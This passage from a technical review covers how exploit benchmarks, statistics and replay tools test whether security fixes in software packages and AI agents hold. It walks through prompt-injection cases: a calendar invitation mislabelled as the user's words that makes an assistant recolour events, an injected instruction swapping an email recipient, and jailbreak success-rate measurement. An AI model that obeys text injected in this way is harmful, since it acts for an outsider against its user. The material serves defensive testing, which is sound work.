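x.js passed 1,159 exploits in 965 packages. The researchers inspected 100 of these and found all of them genuine. They also inspected 30 exploits for which x.js had found no path from input to dangerous operation, and in every case the fault lay in the analysis or its input data, not the exploit. The rules therefore seem more likely to reject a good exploit than to accept a bad one, which is preferable for a benchmark.

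### What "valid" means

x.js found a patched version for 947 advisories and tried the exploit on each. If the exploit still ran but the validate phase found no effect, x.js labelled the patch valid. This happened for 812 patches. The exploit still worked on 94, and the other 41 would not install or had disappeared.

x.js counts those 41 as invalid patches, which brings the total to 14%, but they are really missing results. Among the 906 patches that it could test, about 10% failed. *P2Patch* (2026), which concerns automated repair, gives each test a third possible outcome, inconclusive, because a timeout or a failed build is no evidence either way.

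Afonso and colleagues point out that a "valid" label means only that the patch blocks the tested exploit. OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak would probably have been labeled valid because it stopped the original attack, even though it didn't stop the later variant.

Even the narrow claim can be wrong, because an exploit may run without error and still miss its target. In *CrossPloit*, Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for vulnerable older releases of Python web packages that four databases did not list as affected. They confirmed 149, but the published exploit worked unchanged on only 22. In one old release of the web framework Django, the exploit did nothing because the release lacked the branch of code the exploit relied on. A different input reached the same faulty routine through another branch.

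These figures come from older releases, not patched ones, so they don't estimate how many of x.js's valid labels are wrong. They do show that a rerun exploit can fail for reasons other than a fix. A control like Garware's for PraisonAI, which requires a legitimate request to succeed in the same run, would help, but the x.js paper doesn't describe one for patched versions.

The 94 failures do not necessarily mean that the patches are faulty because, as Afonso and colleagues note, an advisory may record the wrong version. They reran each of the 94 exploits on the latest release of its package, and two packages were still exploitable. Every advisory for those two packages lists the latest release as unaffected, and the releases had more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads. The researchers withheld the packages' names while they reported the problem.

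For the other 92, the advisory may have listed a version that came before the fix, or the developers may have completed the fix later. Even if the only mistake was the version number, anyone who installed the listed version was still exposed.

### Counting recurrences

The benchmark also measures how often flaws recur. Afonso and colleagues count an advisory as a recurrence if it reports the same class of flaw as an earlier advisory for the same package, it affects a version released after the earlier patch, and that patch blocked the earlier exploit.

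Recurrences made up 1% to 10% of advisories each year through 2024 and 14% in 2025. In 2026, through July, they made up 45% (125 of 278). OpenClaw had 56 of the 2026 advisories, and 50 of those were recurrences. Without OpenClaw, the 2026 share is still 34%.

Only the first advisory in each class can avoid repeating a class, so with 56 advisories in four classes, at least 52 have to be repeats, however good the repairs are. OpenClaw's 50 is about what one would expect of any package with that many reports, so it can't show that the developers almost never fixed anything properly.

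The gaps between advisories have a similar problem, because they largely compare one young, heavily audited project with a set of old libraries. For recurrences since the start of 2025, the median gap was 11 days in AI agents and tools and 2.8 years in other libraries. At least 41 of the 61 agent recurrences behind that figure must be OpenClaw's, even if all nine recurrences excluded from the timing analysis were OpenClaw's too. OpenClaw's advisories began at the end of January 2026, so none of its gaps could have exceeded about six months.

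Other changes also raise the count. A recurrence can only follow an advisory that has a recorded patch, and the share of advisories without one fell from 44% in 2021 to 6% in 2026. Vulnerable packages have grown too, which leaves more room for several flaws of the same class. Counting each package once, the median size was about 6,100 lines of code in 2026, compared with roughly 250 in 2021–2022.

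### Poor repair, closer scrutiny or AI?

Some recurrences clearly come from poor fixes. lodash, a widely used library of helper functions, had a code-injection flaw that its developers patched in 2021. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4800* (2026), that fix added a check to only one of two inputs that reached the same dangerous operation. The other stayed unchecked for five years. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Lodash package* describes another lodash fix that checked input in one form but could be bypassed with input in another.

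Suwansathit and colleagues attribute a large family of flaws in OpenClaw's command filter to a single assumption, that the harness can identify a command by analysing its text. Patching one variant at a time leaves that assumption in place.

The recurrence count also misses some poor fixes. GitLab describes an OpenClaw fix from 7 March 2026 meant to stop scripts from changing after the user had approved them. The maintainers reviewed it the next day, found it did not cover two of the programs that run such scripts, and completed it on 9 March. One advisory covers both attempts, so the incomplete first attempt is not counted.

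The timing of the recurrences seems to fit people going back through old code far better than it fits poor repair. Of the 25 recurrences in established libraries that came more than a year after the previous advisory, 20 appeared between February and May 2026, following advisories from 2019 to 2023. Two libraries, handlebars and vm2, each received five advisories within four days. For poor repair to explain this timing, repairs would have had to become much worse in 2026, but many of them are older than that.

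Vulnerability reporting rose across GitHub in 2026. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 10,492 reviewed GitHub advisories by 23 September, up from 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three previous years. Only 629 of them were for OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues report that OpenClaw's second wave of reports arrived while its developers were still merging patches for the first. A flaw that had been in the code all along would then count as a recurrence only because someone reported it later.

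Closer scrutiny is therefore the best explanation for most of the rise, but poor fixes can also contribute. In lodash, scrutiny in 2026 exposed a fix that had been inadequate since 2021.

AI probably accounts for some of the scrutiny, but how much is unknown, because x.js does not record how each flaw was found. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that an automated system found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Of these, 2,836 were in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, where code injection and prototype pollution were among the most common classes. But only 85 of the findings matched public records when Unit 42 checked, so this campaign can't have produced many of the advisories in x.js. Most of the 85 became public two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them, which suggests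 that other people were running similar searches.

AI could also be making the fixes worse. Segal and colleagues identified 448 advisories whose fix commits (recorded code changes) credit a coding agent, but they did not study whether those fixes lasted. Afonso and colleagues found such credits in only 12 of the 245 patches from 2026 that they could measure, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

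Testers would learn much more from two additional reruns per recurrence than from the count of recurrences. They could run the earlier exploit on the newly affected version, and the later exploit on the last version before the first fix. x.js already stores the exploits and copies of the package versions they need.

| Earlier exploit on the newly affected version | Later exploit on the version before the first fix | Likely explanation |
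|---|---|---|
| Works | Works or fails | The first fix has stopped working, so this is probably a reintroduced flaw |
| Fails | Works | The later flaw is older than the first fix, which missed it or dealt with a separate bug |
| Fails | Fails | A later change created the flaw, or the exploit does not fit the older version |

In the second case, someone would still have to read the code to tell an incomplete or bypassed fix from an unrelated bug. The third case calls for caution because the *CrossPloit* results show that an exploit written for a new release often fails on an old one with the same flaw.

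### What a listed version proves

These reruns depend on knowing which release contains which fix. OpenClaw's advisories show how maintainers record this. OSV's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc* (2026) concerns a setting that should have kept the agent from loading images outside its workspace. When the maintainers assessed the report, the latest release was 2026.2.23. They entered 2026.2.24 as the patched version before it existed, so that they could publish the advisory as soon as the release was out.

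The advisory would have been wrong from the start if the release had gone out without the fix, but an update dated 25 February confirms that version 2026.2.24 is on npm and contains the fix commit. This shows that the fix reached users, which many advisories don't establish, but it doesn't show that the fix works. The only evidence the advisory lists for that is the project's own checks and test suites.

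A release can also contain a fix commit and still be vulnerable. OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* describes a flaw in how OpenClaw copied files into and out of a sandbox. Version 2026.3.28 included one of the fix commits, but the maintainers judged that it fixed only part of the flaw. The first stable release with the complete fix was 2026.3.31.

The affected version ranges also need careful reading. OSV's *GHSA-6g25-pc82-vfwp* (2026) lists everything up to 2026.2.24 as affected because that was the newest release when the maintainers assessed the report. The image-loading advisory doesn't identify the version that introduced the flaw, so the database treats all earlier releases as affected by default. Such a range can't show whether a flaw is older than a previous fix.

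Databases sometimes list two fixed versions for the same flaw. For one lodash flaw, OSV gives 4.18.1 in one field and 4.18.0 in another. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting lodash package, versions &lt;4.18.1* (2026) explains that 4.18.0 was supposed to fix the flaw, but the developers withdrew support for it because it broke something else. The discrepancy may therefore be about usability rather than security, and running the exploit on 4.18.0 would show whether that version fixes the flaw.

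Working from commits avoids some of this confusion. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built OpenClawBench by pairing OpenClaw advisories with the code changes that fixed them. They started with 602 advisories, looked up the fix commits in OSV, and used the code immediately before each fix as the vulnerable version. They report 446 usable pairs. But according to the paper's appendix, they found commit links for only 365 of the advisories, which is too few to produce 446 pairs.

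When an advisory linked to several commits, the researchers used the first. This is reasonable for finding vulnerable code, since the code before the first attempted fix should have the whole flaw. Using the first commit to find fixed code would be a mistake, because that fix may be incomplete, as it is in the March script advisory.

OpenClawBench can't show whether any fix worked, because the researchers ran no exploits and included no patched code. They built it to measure how many known flaws a code scanner detects. A scanner gets credit for any warning in a file that the fix changed, so a scanner that gave the same warning before and after the fix would score as well as one that stopped warning after it. Adding the repaired files as controls would make the benchmark a partial test of fixes.

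### How much carries over to context assembly

x.js leaves out 74 advisories because the package produces something unsafe but another component does the harm. One of these packages turns a list of arguments into a command line and fails to neutralise dangerous input, but it never runs the command. An application has to do that. Context assembly works in the same way, since the harness builds a text and the harm comes when the model reads and follows it. Under its current rules, x.js would therefore exclude most prompt-injection flaws even if somebody added a class for them. The researchers plan to cover flaws of this shape by pairing each package with an application that uses it.

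A test of context assembly can also place the oracle earlier and treat a wrong label or role as the effect, as the test proposed for OpenClaw's system events does. That test fits easily into the four phases, sending its marked phrase in the exploit phase and inspecting the context in the validate phase. The ban on cheating still applies, so the exploit phase may not write to the message list or call the prompt-building code directly. Either could put the phrase in a trusted position that no outsider could reach.

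x.js's tracking of input might be even more useful here. It follows marked text when a program joins it to other text, which is most of what context assembly does. A test could then detect a stranger's words in the system prompt even after the harness had trimmed or reformatted them, when a search for the exact phrase would fail. The tracking stops being informative at the model, whose output depends on everything it has read.

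Zhang and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require running an agent. One of their scanner rules covers the directory-name flaw that OpenClaw fixed in February. It gives a warning wherever a function inserts a folder path into a system prompt without calling a known cleaning function. A project could run this rule on every release to catch new code that repeats the mistake. But the rule identifies cleaning functions by name, so it would miss a later change that broke one without removing it. People also have to sort through the results. When the researchers ran their full set of rules on OpenClaw's code from June 2026, only six of the 50 warnings they sampled were correct.

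Agents also make the tests more fragile. In x.js, the median exploit phase was seven lines long in 2026, but the setup phase had grown to 27, because larger packages may need a server or a database before an attack can start. An agent also needs a model connection, a messaging account and a saved conversation. A new release can change any of these, and each change can stop an old exploit from working without fixing the flaw.

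## AgentAssay: deciding whether a varying agent has got worse

The exploits in x.js attack ordinary code, so a single run usually shows whether an exploit still works. But a prompt-injection test with a live model may pass one day and fail the next even though nobody has changed the agent. The developers must then work out whether a fix has failed or the attack always had a small chance of success. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source Python tool from March 2026 that applies standard statistics to this problem.

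### Why the same test gives different results

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the server always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Other users' requests can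 therefore slightly change the probabilities of tokens, and if two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose a different one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of graphics processors can also affect the output.

Caching has a similar effect. Most servers save time by reusing their calculations for the part of a conversation they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 multi-step tasks at temperature 0, sending one request at a time so that batches couldn't vary. With reuse turned off, every token was identical from run to run. With one small model, turning reuse on changed the output in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the server stored the model's weights in a compressed four-bit format.

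Some server software can prevent part of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode whose results don't depend on batch size. The mode is optional and slows the server down, and someone testing a hosted product can't turn it on.

Small differences matter more for agents than for chatbots because each action affects the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times, covering 500 programming tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations. The best and worst scores from ten identical attempts at the full set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. One pair of runs at temperature 0 matched for the first 93 tokens, and then the wording differed slightly.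 One run then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

The agent's environment also varies. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model and harness scored six percentage points apart when run with the least and the most computing resources. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, although they didn't measure this formally. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark Anthropic used, has since adjusted its tasks' resources using Anthropic's method.

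All these measurements concern how well agents perform tasks, not how well they resist attacks. But an agent that reads an injected instruction runs on the same servers and takes the same long series of steps, so its response to that instruction will vary for the same reasons.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the invitation attack on the calendar assistant succeeds in 2% of attempts. The chance that it fails in all 20 independent runs is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Twenty clean runs only rule out success rates above about 14%.

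To reject a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs a number of clean runs, *n*, that would all miss the attack less than 5% of the time:

> 0.98^n < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3

The tester therefore needs 149 clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 for a 1% rate. Dividing three by the rate gives approximately the number of clean runs needed.

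An attacker has a much easier job, because one success is enough. With 50 independent tries, each with a 2% chance of success, the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). Even 149 clean runs don't show that the attack never works, because an attack with a true success rate of 1% would still fail all 149 times in 22% of cases.

Fewer runs are enough if the tester only wants to know whether the old flaw has fully returned. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, as OpenAI reported for one email, and the fix has disappeared, five runs will all be clean only 3% of the time. Kaur points out that a clean result is informative only if the attack succeeds much more often against an unsafe system than against a safe one. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against the unsafe system and 10% against the safe one, so the safe system is nine times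 as likely to produce a clean run. A regression test should therefore use the most reliable known version of the old attack, and the tester should measure its success rate in the usual trial run on the last affected release.

### Comparing two releases

Now suppose the attack succeeds once in 100 runs on the old release and six times in 100 on the new one. If both releases were equally vulnerable, chance would divide the seven successes at least this unevenly about 12% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* = 0.12). The sixfold rise in the observed rate is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

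This doesn't show that the new release is just as safe, since 100 runs are too few to tell. The number needed for each release is approximately

> n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the true success rates on the two releases. The value of *a* depends on the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and *b* on the acceptable risk of missing a real change. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, in a test that looks only for a rise, *a* is 1.645. For a 10% risk of a miss, *b* is 1.282. With rates of 1% and 6%, the tester needs about 230 runs of each release.

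A suite with many attacks is also more likely to raise a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each of 40 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will occur about 87% of the time (1 − 0.95^40). Developers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. To reduce false alarms, AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which orders the *p*-values from smallest to largest and applies stricter limits to the smallest ones. With 40 checks, the smallest has to be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125.

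The correction makes real changes harder to detect, so the tester needs more runs. Repeating only the checks that raise an alarm, using new runs, needs fewer runs overall. The chance that at least one of the 40 checks raises a false alarm both times is about 10%.

| What the tester wants to know | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Has an attack that used to work half the time fully returned? | 5, all clean |
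| Is the success rate below 2%? | 149, all clean |
| Is the success rate below 1%? | 299, all clean |
| Has the rate risen from 1% to 6%? | About 230 of each release |
| The same, as one of 40 checks with the correction | About 490 of each release |

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that price, 149 runs of each of 40 attacks would cost roughly $30,000 to $90,000 per release.

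### AgentAssay's verdicts

AgentAssay gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The tester sets a threshold, such as resisting at least 98% of attempts. AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates consistent with the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

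In one of Bhardwaj's examples, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. After 50 runs, the range begins at about 79%, and after 100 at about 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the range begins just above 85%, so the agent passes.

The formula is slightly stricter than the calculation for clean runs above, so an agent needs 189 clean runs to pass a 98% threshold, not 149. Bhardwaj recommends a limit of 30 runs per scenario for routine automated testing, but 30 clean runs only show that the agent resists at least 89% of attempts. With that limit, no agent could pass at 98%, and AgentAssay would refer every good result to a person for review as inconclusive.

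For security tests, a threshold is a better choice than a comparison between releases. In the example with one and six successes, a 98% threshold gives the old release an inconclusive verdict and fails the new one, although Fisher's test found no significant difference between them. A threshold also detects a flaw that was equally bad in both releases, which a comparison can't do.

AgentAssay can also compare releases, but the settings for this need care. It reports a failure only if the drop in the pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum set by the tester. It reports a pass if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to detect a drop of the minimum size. Bhardwaj's sample configuration sets the minimum at ten percentage points. With that setting and Fisher's test, a release whose attack success rate rose from 1% to 6% over 100 runs would pass.

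A minimum of five points would make the verdict inconclusive. But Bhardwaj also allows the *Z*-test, an approximation that is less reliable when successes are rare, and the same release fails under that test (the one-sided *p*-value is 0.03, compared with 0.06 for Fisher's test). A project should choose both the minimum and the test before it sees any results.

### Stopping early

A tester who checks the results after every run and stops as soon as they look significant will get far too many false alarms. AgentAssay avoids this by using Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score and accounts for the repeated checks.

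Suppose a 1% attack success rate is acceptable and 6% is not. Each clean run subtracts 0.05 from the score, because it is slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each successful attack adds 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6, because it is six times as likely at the higher rate. With a 5% risk of failing a good release and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, a release passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. It therefore passes after 44 clean runs in a row, and fails if the attack succeeds twice in the first 15 runs.

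The test needs fewer runs because its scope is narrow. An attack that works 2% of the time still has a 41% chance of producing 44 clean runs in a row.

For a required pass rate of 90% and a minimum drop of ten points, Bhardwaj says that a fixed test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test averages 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The paper's formulas give about 190 for the fixed test and 54 for the sequential test in both cases. The sequential test still needs fewer runs on average, but anyone planning how many to run should redo the calculation.

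### Comparing traces and saving runs

A pass or fail verdict leaves out most of what happened in a run. AgentAssay also turns the trace of each run into 14 numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint. These numbers describe how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost.

AgentAssay combines overlapping measurements and then compares the average fingerprints of two releases with Hotelling's *T*² test:

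> T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × D²

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of runs, and *D* is the distance between the two averages relative to the normal variation between runs. The method can detect a change even when both releases pass every test, for example if the new one takes twice as many steps.

For prompt injection, the fingerprint has a serious gap because it records which tools the agent used but not the arguments it passed to them. If an invitation makes the calendar assistant recolour events, the extra tool call may show up. But if a user asks an agent to send an email and an injected instruction changes only the recipient, the fingerprint could be identical. A harmless change that makes answers shorter could also look like a regression. A changed fingerprint is therefore a good reason to read some traces, but the fingerprint can't serve as the oracle for a security test.

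AgentAssay's other ways of saving money also suit quality testing better than security testing. One starts with ten calibration runs and plans fewer tests for an agent whose fingerprints vary little, but an agent that looks steady in ten runs can still fall for an attack once in 50. Another runs some tests on a cheaper model that behaves similarly, but similar use of tools doesn't mean similar resistance to injected text. A third starts the sequential test from the results of an earlier release. Its error limits hold only if the pass rate has changed by no more than half the drop the test is designed to detect, so it largely assumes there has been no regression.

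AgentAssay can also recheck recorded traces without running the agent again, which helps when developers want to apply a better oracle to old runs. But traces from the old release can't show how the new one behaves, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that regression tests need new runs.

### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay with five models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227. The first 5,250 runs measured how much the agents varied. The average run used between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, compared with about 426,000 in the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. Small differences therefore had much less opportunity to grow in AgentAssay's tasks.

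The second experiment compared five methods on four of the models. The table gives the averages, with what Bhardwaj calls "detection power" in the last column.

| Method | Runs per check | Cost per check | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential stopping | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Stopping and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with calibration | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
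| Full system, with recorded traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The agents passed every task in this experiment, so the sequential test stopped after exactly 22 runs each time. The 78% saving follows from the test's settings and would be smaller for an agent that sometimes failed. The last column contains zeros because there was also no change in the pass rate to detect.

The 86% figure is harder to interpret. The paper describes no deliberate change to the agents, and tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. If both sets of runs came from the same agent, the detections were false alarms. The paper's text also gives about 80% where its table gives 86%, and 98% where the table gives 94%. The full system's cost of zero excludes the runs that produced the recorded traces.

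None of these results concern security, and Bhardwaj lists deliberate manipulation among the conditions the experiments didn't cover. This gap is common in agent testing. Huo and colleagues cite evidence from open-source projects that only 7–8% of agent tests cover security, performance and other requirements beyond basic function. AgentAssay's three verdicts and its stopping rule use well-established statistics, so they can be used for security tests with suitable settings. The claims about fingerprints need an experiment that deliberately breaks a fix and checks whether AgentAssay detects it.

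### When runs are not independent

The calculations above assume that the runs are independent, which may be false. If a provider caches its answer to a prompt and returns it every time, 149 runs provide no more evidence than one. The provider might also update the model partway through the test, or a busy server might affect every run in the same hour.

Repeated runs of the same attack also tend to agree with one another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks and not between runs of one task. Suppose that a tester runs 15 attacks ten times each and the correlation is 0.2. For estimating the average success rate of attacks of this kind, a standard formula makes the 150 runs worth only about 54 independent ones:

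> 150 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 54

The tester can reduce the problem by alternating between the old and new releases, so that both run under the same conditions. Anthropic recommends running public tests at several times and on several days. Bhardwaj suggests varying the temperature and the random seed to avoid stored answers. Changing the seed is sensible, but changing the temperature tests a configuration that users don't have.

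The analysis can also treat each attack, instead of each run, as one observation. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) does something similar, using a sign test on coding agents that all worked on the same tasks. For a security suite, the tester would count the attacks that became more successful on the new release and those that became less successful. If ten attacks changed and nine became more successful, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

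Making the model server fully repeatable would help developers debug a failure, but it would not solve the problem. Developers would see only one of the agent's possible responses, and an attacker could get a different one by changing a few words.

### When the judge is wrong

Many tests use a second language model to read the agent's output and decide whether the attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses such judges in tests of jailbreaking, where users try to make a model break its own rules. It points out that the judge is an imperfect stand-in for what the tester wants to measure.

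Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low rate. Suppose that an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, and the judge recognises 80% of the successes but also wrongly reports a success in 3% of harmless runs. The measured rate is

> 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.5%

About two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. Suppose the next release explains its refusals at greater length, and the judge wrongly marks 6% of harmless runs as successes. The measured rate rises to 7.5%, although the agent is no more vulnerable.

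Bhardwaj treats the measured pass rate as the agent's true pass rate multiplied by the judge's accuracy. This leaves out cases where the judge passes a bad run, which is the most dangerous mistake in a security test. If the judge misses 20% of successful attacks, ruling out a 2% attack success rate takes 186 clean runs instead of 149.

The best solution is to avoid a model judge where possible, as Bhardwaj also recommends. Ordinary code can check whether an email left the machine or an event changed colour. If a test needs a judge because the attack affects only the agent's answer, as when the calendar assistant leaves out a meeting, people should label a sample from each release and measure the judge's two error rates. The tester can then correct the result:

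> true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of successes recognised − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.045 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2%. The correction is unreliable when the false alarm rate is higher than the rate of real successes, because a small error in the false alarm rate can exceed the real success rate. For rare attacks, having a person read every run the judge reports is better.

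Runs that never finish are missing results, like the patches that x.js could not install. *ARIA* (2026) tested an agent that checks car infotainment systems, running six scenarios five times each. Three scenarios gave the same outcome every time, and 25 of the 30 runs matched the usual result for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error rather than from conflicting verdicts. If 30 of 149 runs in a security test crash before the agent reads the attack and the other 119 are clean, the tester can rule out only attack success rates above about 2.5%.

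### When one attack always works

A suite of 50 attacks might have an average success rate of 2% because each one works occasionally, or because one always works and the other 49 never do. The second case is much worse, because an attacker who knows that attack needs only one attempt.

Real agents are often closer to the second case. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), one model gave the same outcome in all three attempts on 93% of tasks, and two others did so on 78–79%. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent solved 34.4% of programming tasks on the first try. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 88% within five tries, but it solved only 52.9% because it kept failing the same tasks.

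Both results concern ordinary work, but Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreaking. They tested 100 harmful requests at different temperatures. The average success rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the rates for individual requests spread out considerably. They also warn against comparing a success rate for single attempts with one that counts the best of many, because the same agent could score 2% by the first measure and 64% by the second.

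The remedy is to report each attack separately. AgentAssay can do this if the tester makes every attack its own scenario, because one failed scenario fails the whole suite. A project that can't run every attack 149 times can still run each of 50 attacks five times, for a total of 250 runs. Five runs are certain to find an attack that always works, and they have a 97% chance of finding one that works half the time. They have about a 90% chance of missing one that works 2% of the time, so the project should use its remaining runs on attacks that have succeeded before.

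## Chronicle: turning a recorded failure into a repeatable test

A developer can rerun a failed agent session many times without seeing the failure again, so a successful rerun doesn't show that a fix worked. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 54 successful agent runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

Chronicle, an open-source Python tool from September 2026, records the original failed run. Developers can then test the repaired code against the same bad answer as often as they like, without waiting for the model to repeat its mistake.

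### What Chronicle records

The developer marks each function whose result could vary, such as a call to the model, a tool, or a search of stored documents. Each marked function is a "boundary". Whenever the program calls one, Chronicle saves the input and output, along with details such as the model version. The records of one run make up a "trace". Chronicle identifies each record by the function's name and a count, so the second call to "agent" is agent [2].

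Microsoft engineers Chawla and Koul (2026) demonstrated Chronicle in a conference talk, *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*. They advise against recording network traffic instead, because many tools and memory lookups run inside the program and never reach the network. Context assembly also happens inside the program, so a network recorder would capture the finished prompt with the wrong label already in it, but not the separate pieces that the harness joined.

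In Chronicle's example, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of a stock priced at $190 a share. The model puts 1,000 in the quantity field, and the agent sells $190,000 of stock. The broker's server reports success, so no alarm goes off. The trace shows that the wrong quantity was already in the model's request when it reached the order tool.

Chronicle doesn't automatically record a function's side effects. This would matter for a flaw like the one in OpenAI's Codex workflow, where one step could write an instruction file that the next step read. If a replay used the recorded result of the first step instead of running it, the file would not exist, and a test could pass just because the file was missing. The tester would have to recreate the file or make the code that reads it a boundary too.

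### Full replay and cut-point replay

In full replay, Chronicle returns the recorded result at every boundary. This recreates the failed run without calling the model or any tool, which helps developers find the cause. But it can't test a repair inside a boundary. If the developer adds a check to the order tool, full replay skips the new code and returns the old result, a sale of 1,000 shares.

Cut-point replay lets the developer choose which boundaries come from the record and which run live. For the stock agent, Chawla and Koul took the model's bad order from the record and ran the repaired tool live. The test passed because the tool blocked the order. They also called the model live to write the final reply to the user, but a tester could take that reply from the record too and not call the model at all.

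A live tool has real effects, so it needs a sandbox or a test account. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, the documentation for another replay product, warns that tools run live by default and that replaying a refund would refund the card again.

### A wrong label, replayed

Suppose someone recorded the green-calendar attack on version 1.0 of the calendar assistant. The harness labelled the description in the stranger's invitation as the user's words, and the model's request to recolour the events went through.

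Version 1.1 labels the description as tool output. To test this change, the developer reuses the recorded model answers and calendar output, and runs the rest live on a test calendar.

| Step | Source | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first answer | Record | Asks to read the calendar | Same |
| Calendar tool | Record | Returns the invitation | Same |
| Context assembly | Live code | User's label, so the label test fails | Tool label, so the label test passes |
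| Model's second answer | Record | Asks to recolour the events | Same |
| Calendar change | Live code | Events turn green | Events turn green |

The label test checks the assembled context just before the second model call and uses the same kinds of control as the tests proposed for OpenClaw. A harmless change, such as clearer wording in the standing instructions, should not change the result. No step in the table calls the model.

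In the last row, version 1.1 still turns the events green, although the label fix worked as intended. The second answer comes from version 1.0, when the model received the invitation as the user's words. A test that required the events to keep their colour would fail here, but the failure would not be evidence against the new label.

If version 1.2 asks the user before changing anything, the same old answer becomes very useful as the canned request for testing that check. The test passes if the calendar stays unchanged until the user agrees.

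### Six simulated failures

Chronicle's benchmark contains six recorded failures, with simulated model calls. Recording added 23 microseconds each time a run crossed a boundary, about 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions. For all six failures, the cut-point test failed on the faulty code and passed on code with a guard and on code with a harmless change.

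The benchmark also includes a mutation study, which deliberately breaks the guards in various ways to check whether the tests detect it. The cut-point tests caught every broken guard that let the recorded unsafe action through, while a comparison test that took every boundary from the record caught none.

Much of this follows from the design. Full replay makes no model calls because it has a recorded answer for each one, and the comparison test could not catch a broken guard because it never ran the guard. An ordinary unit test that passes the recorded order to the repaired tool would be a fairer comparison. The write-up of Chawla and Koul's talk includes such a test, written in about 20 lines of Python without Chronicle. Chronicle's advantage over this kind of test is probably convenience, especially when a failure depends on a long history that would be tedious to rebuild by hand.

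Six successes are also weak evidence that the method works in general. A method that worked on only 61% of failures would still succeed on all six randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.61^6), and these six incidents were picked for a benchmark rather than at random. Because the model calls were simulated, the benchmark also provides little evidence about long sessions with a real model.

The mutation result covers only the recorded action. A guard that blocked an order for exactly 1,000 shares but allowed one for 999 would pass. Replay is therefore much better at detecting a reintroduced flaw than a bypassed fix.

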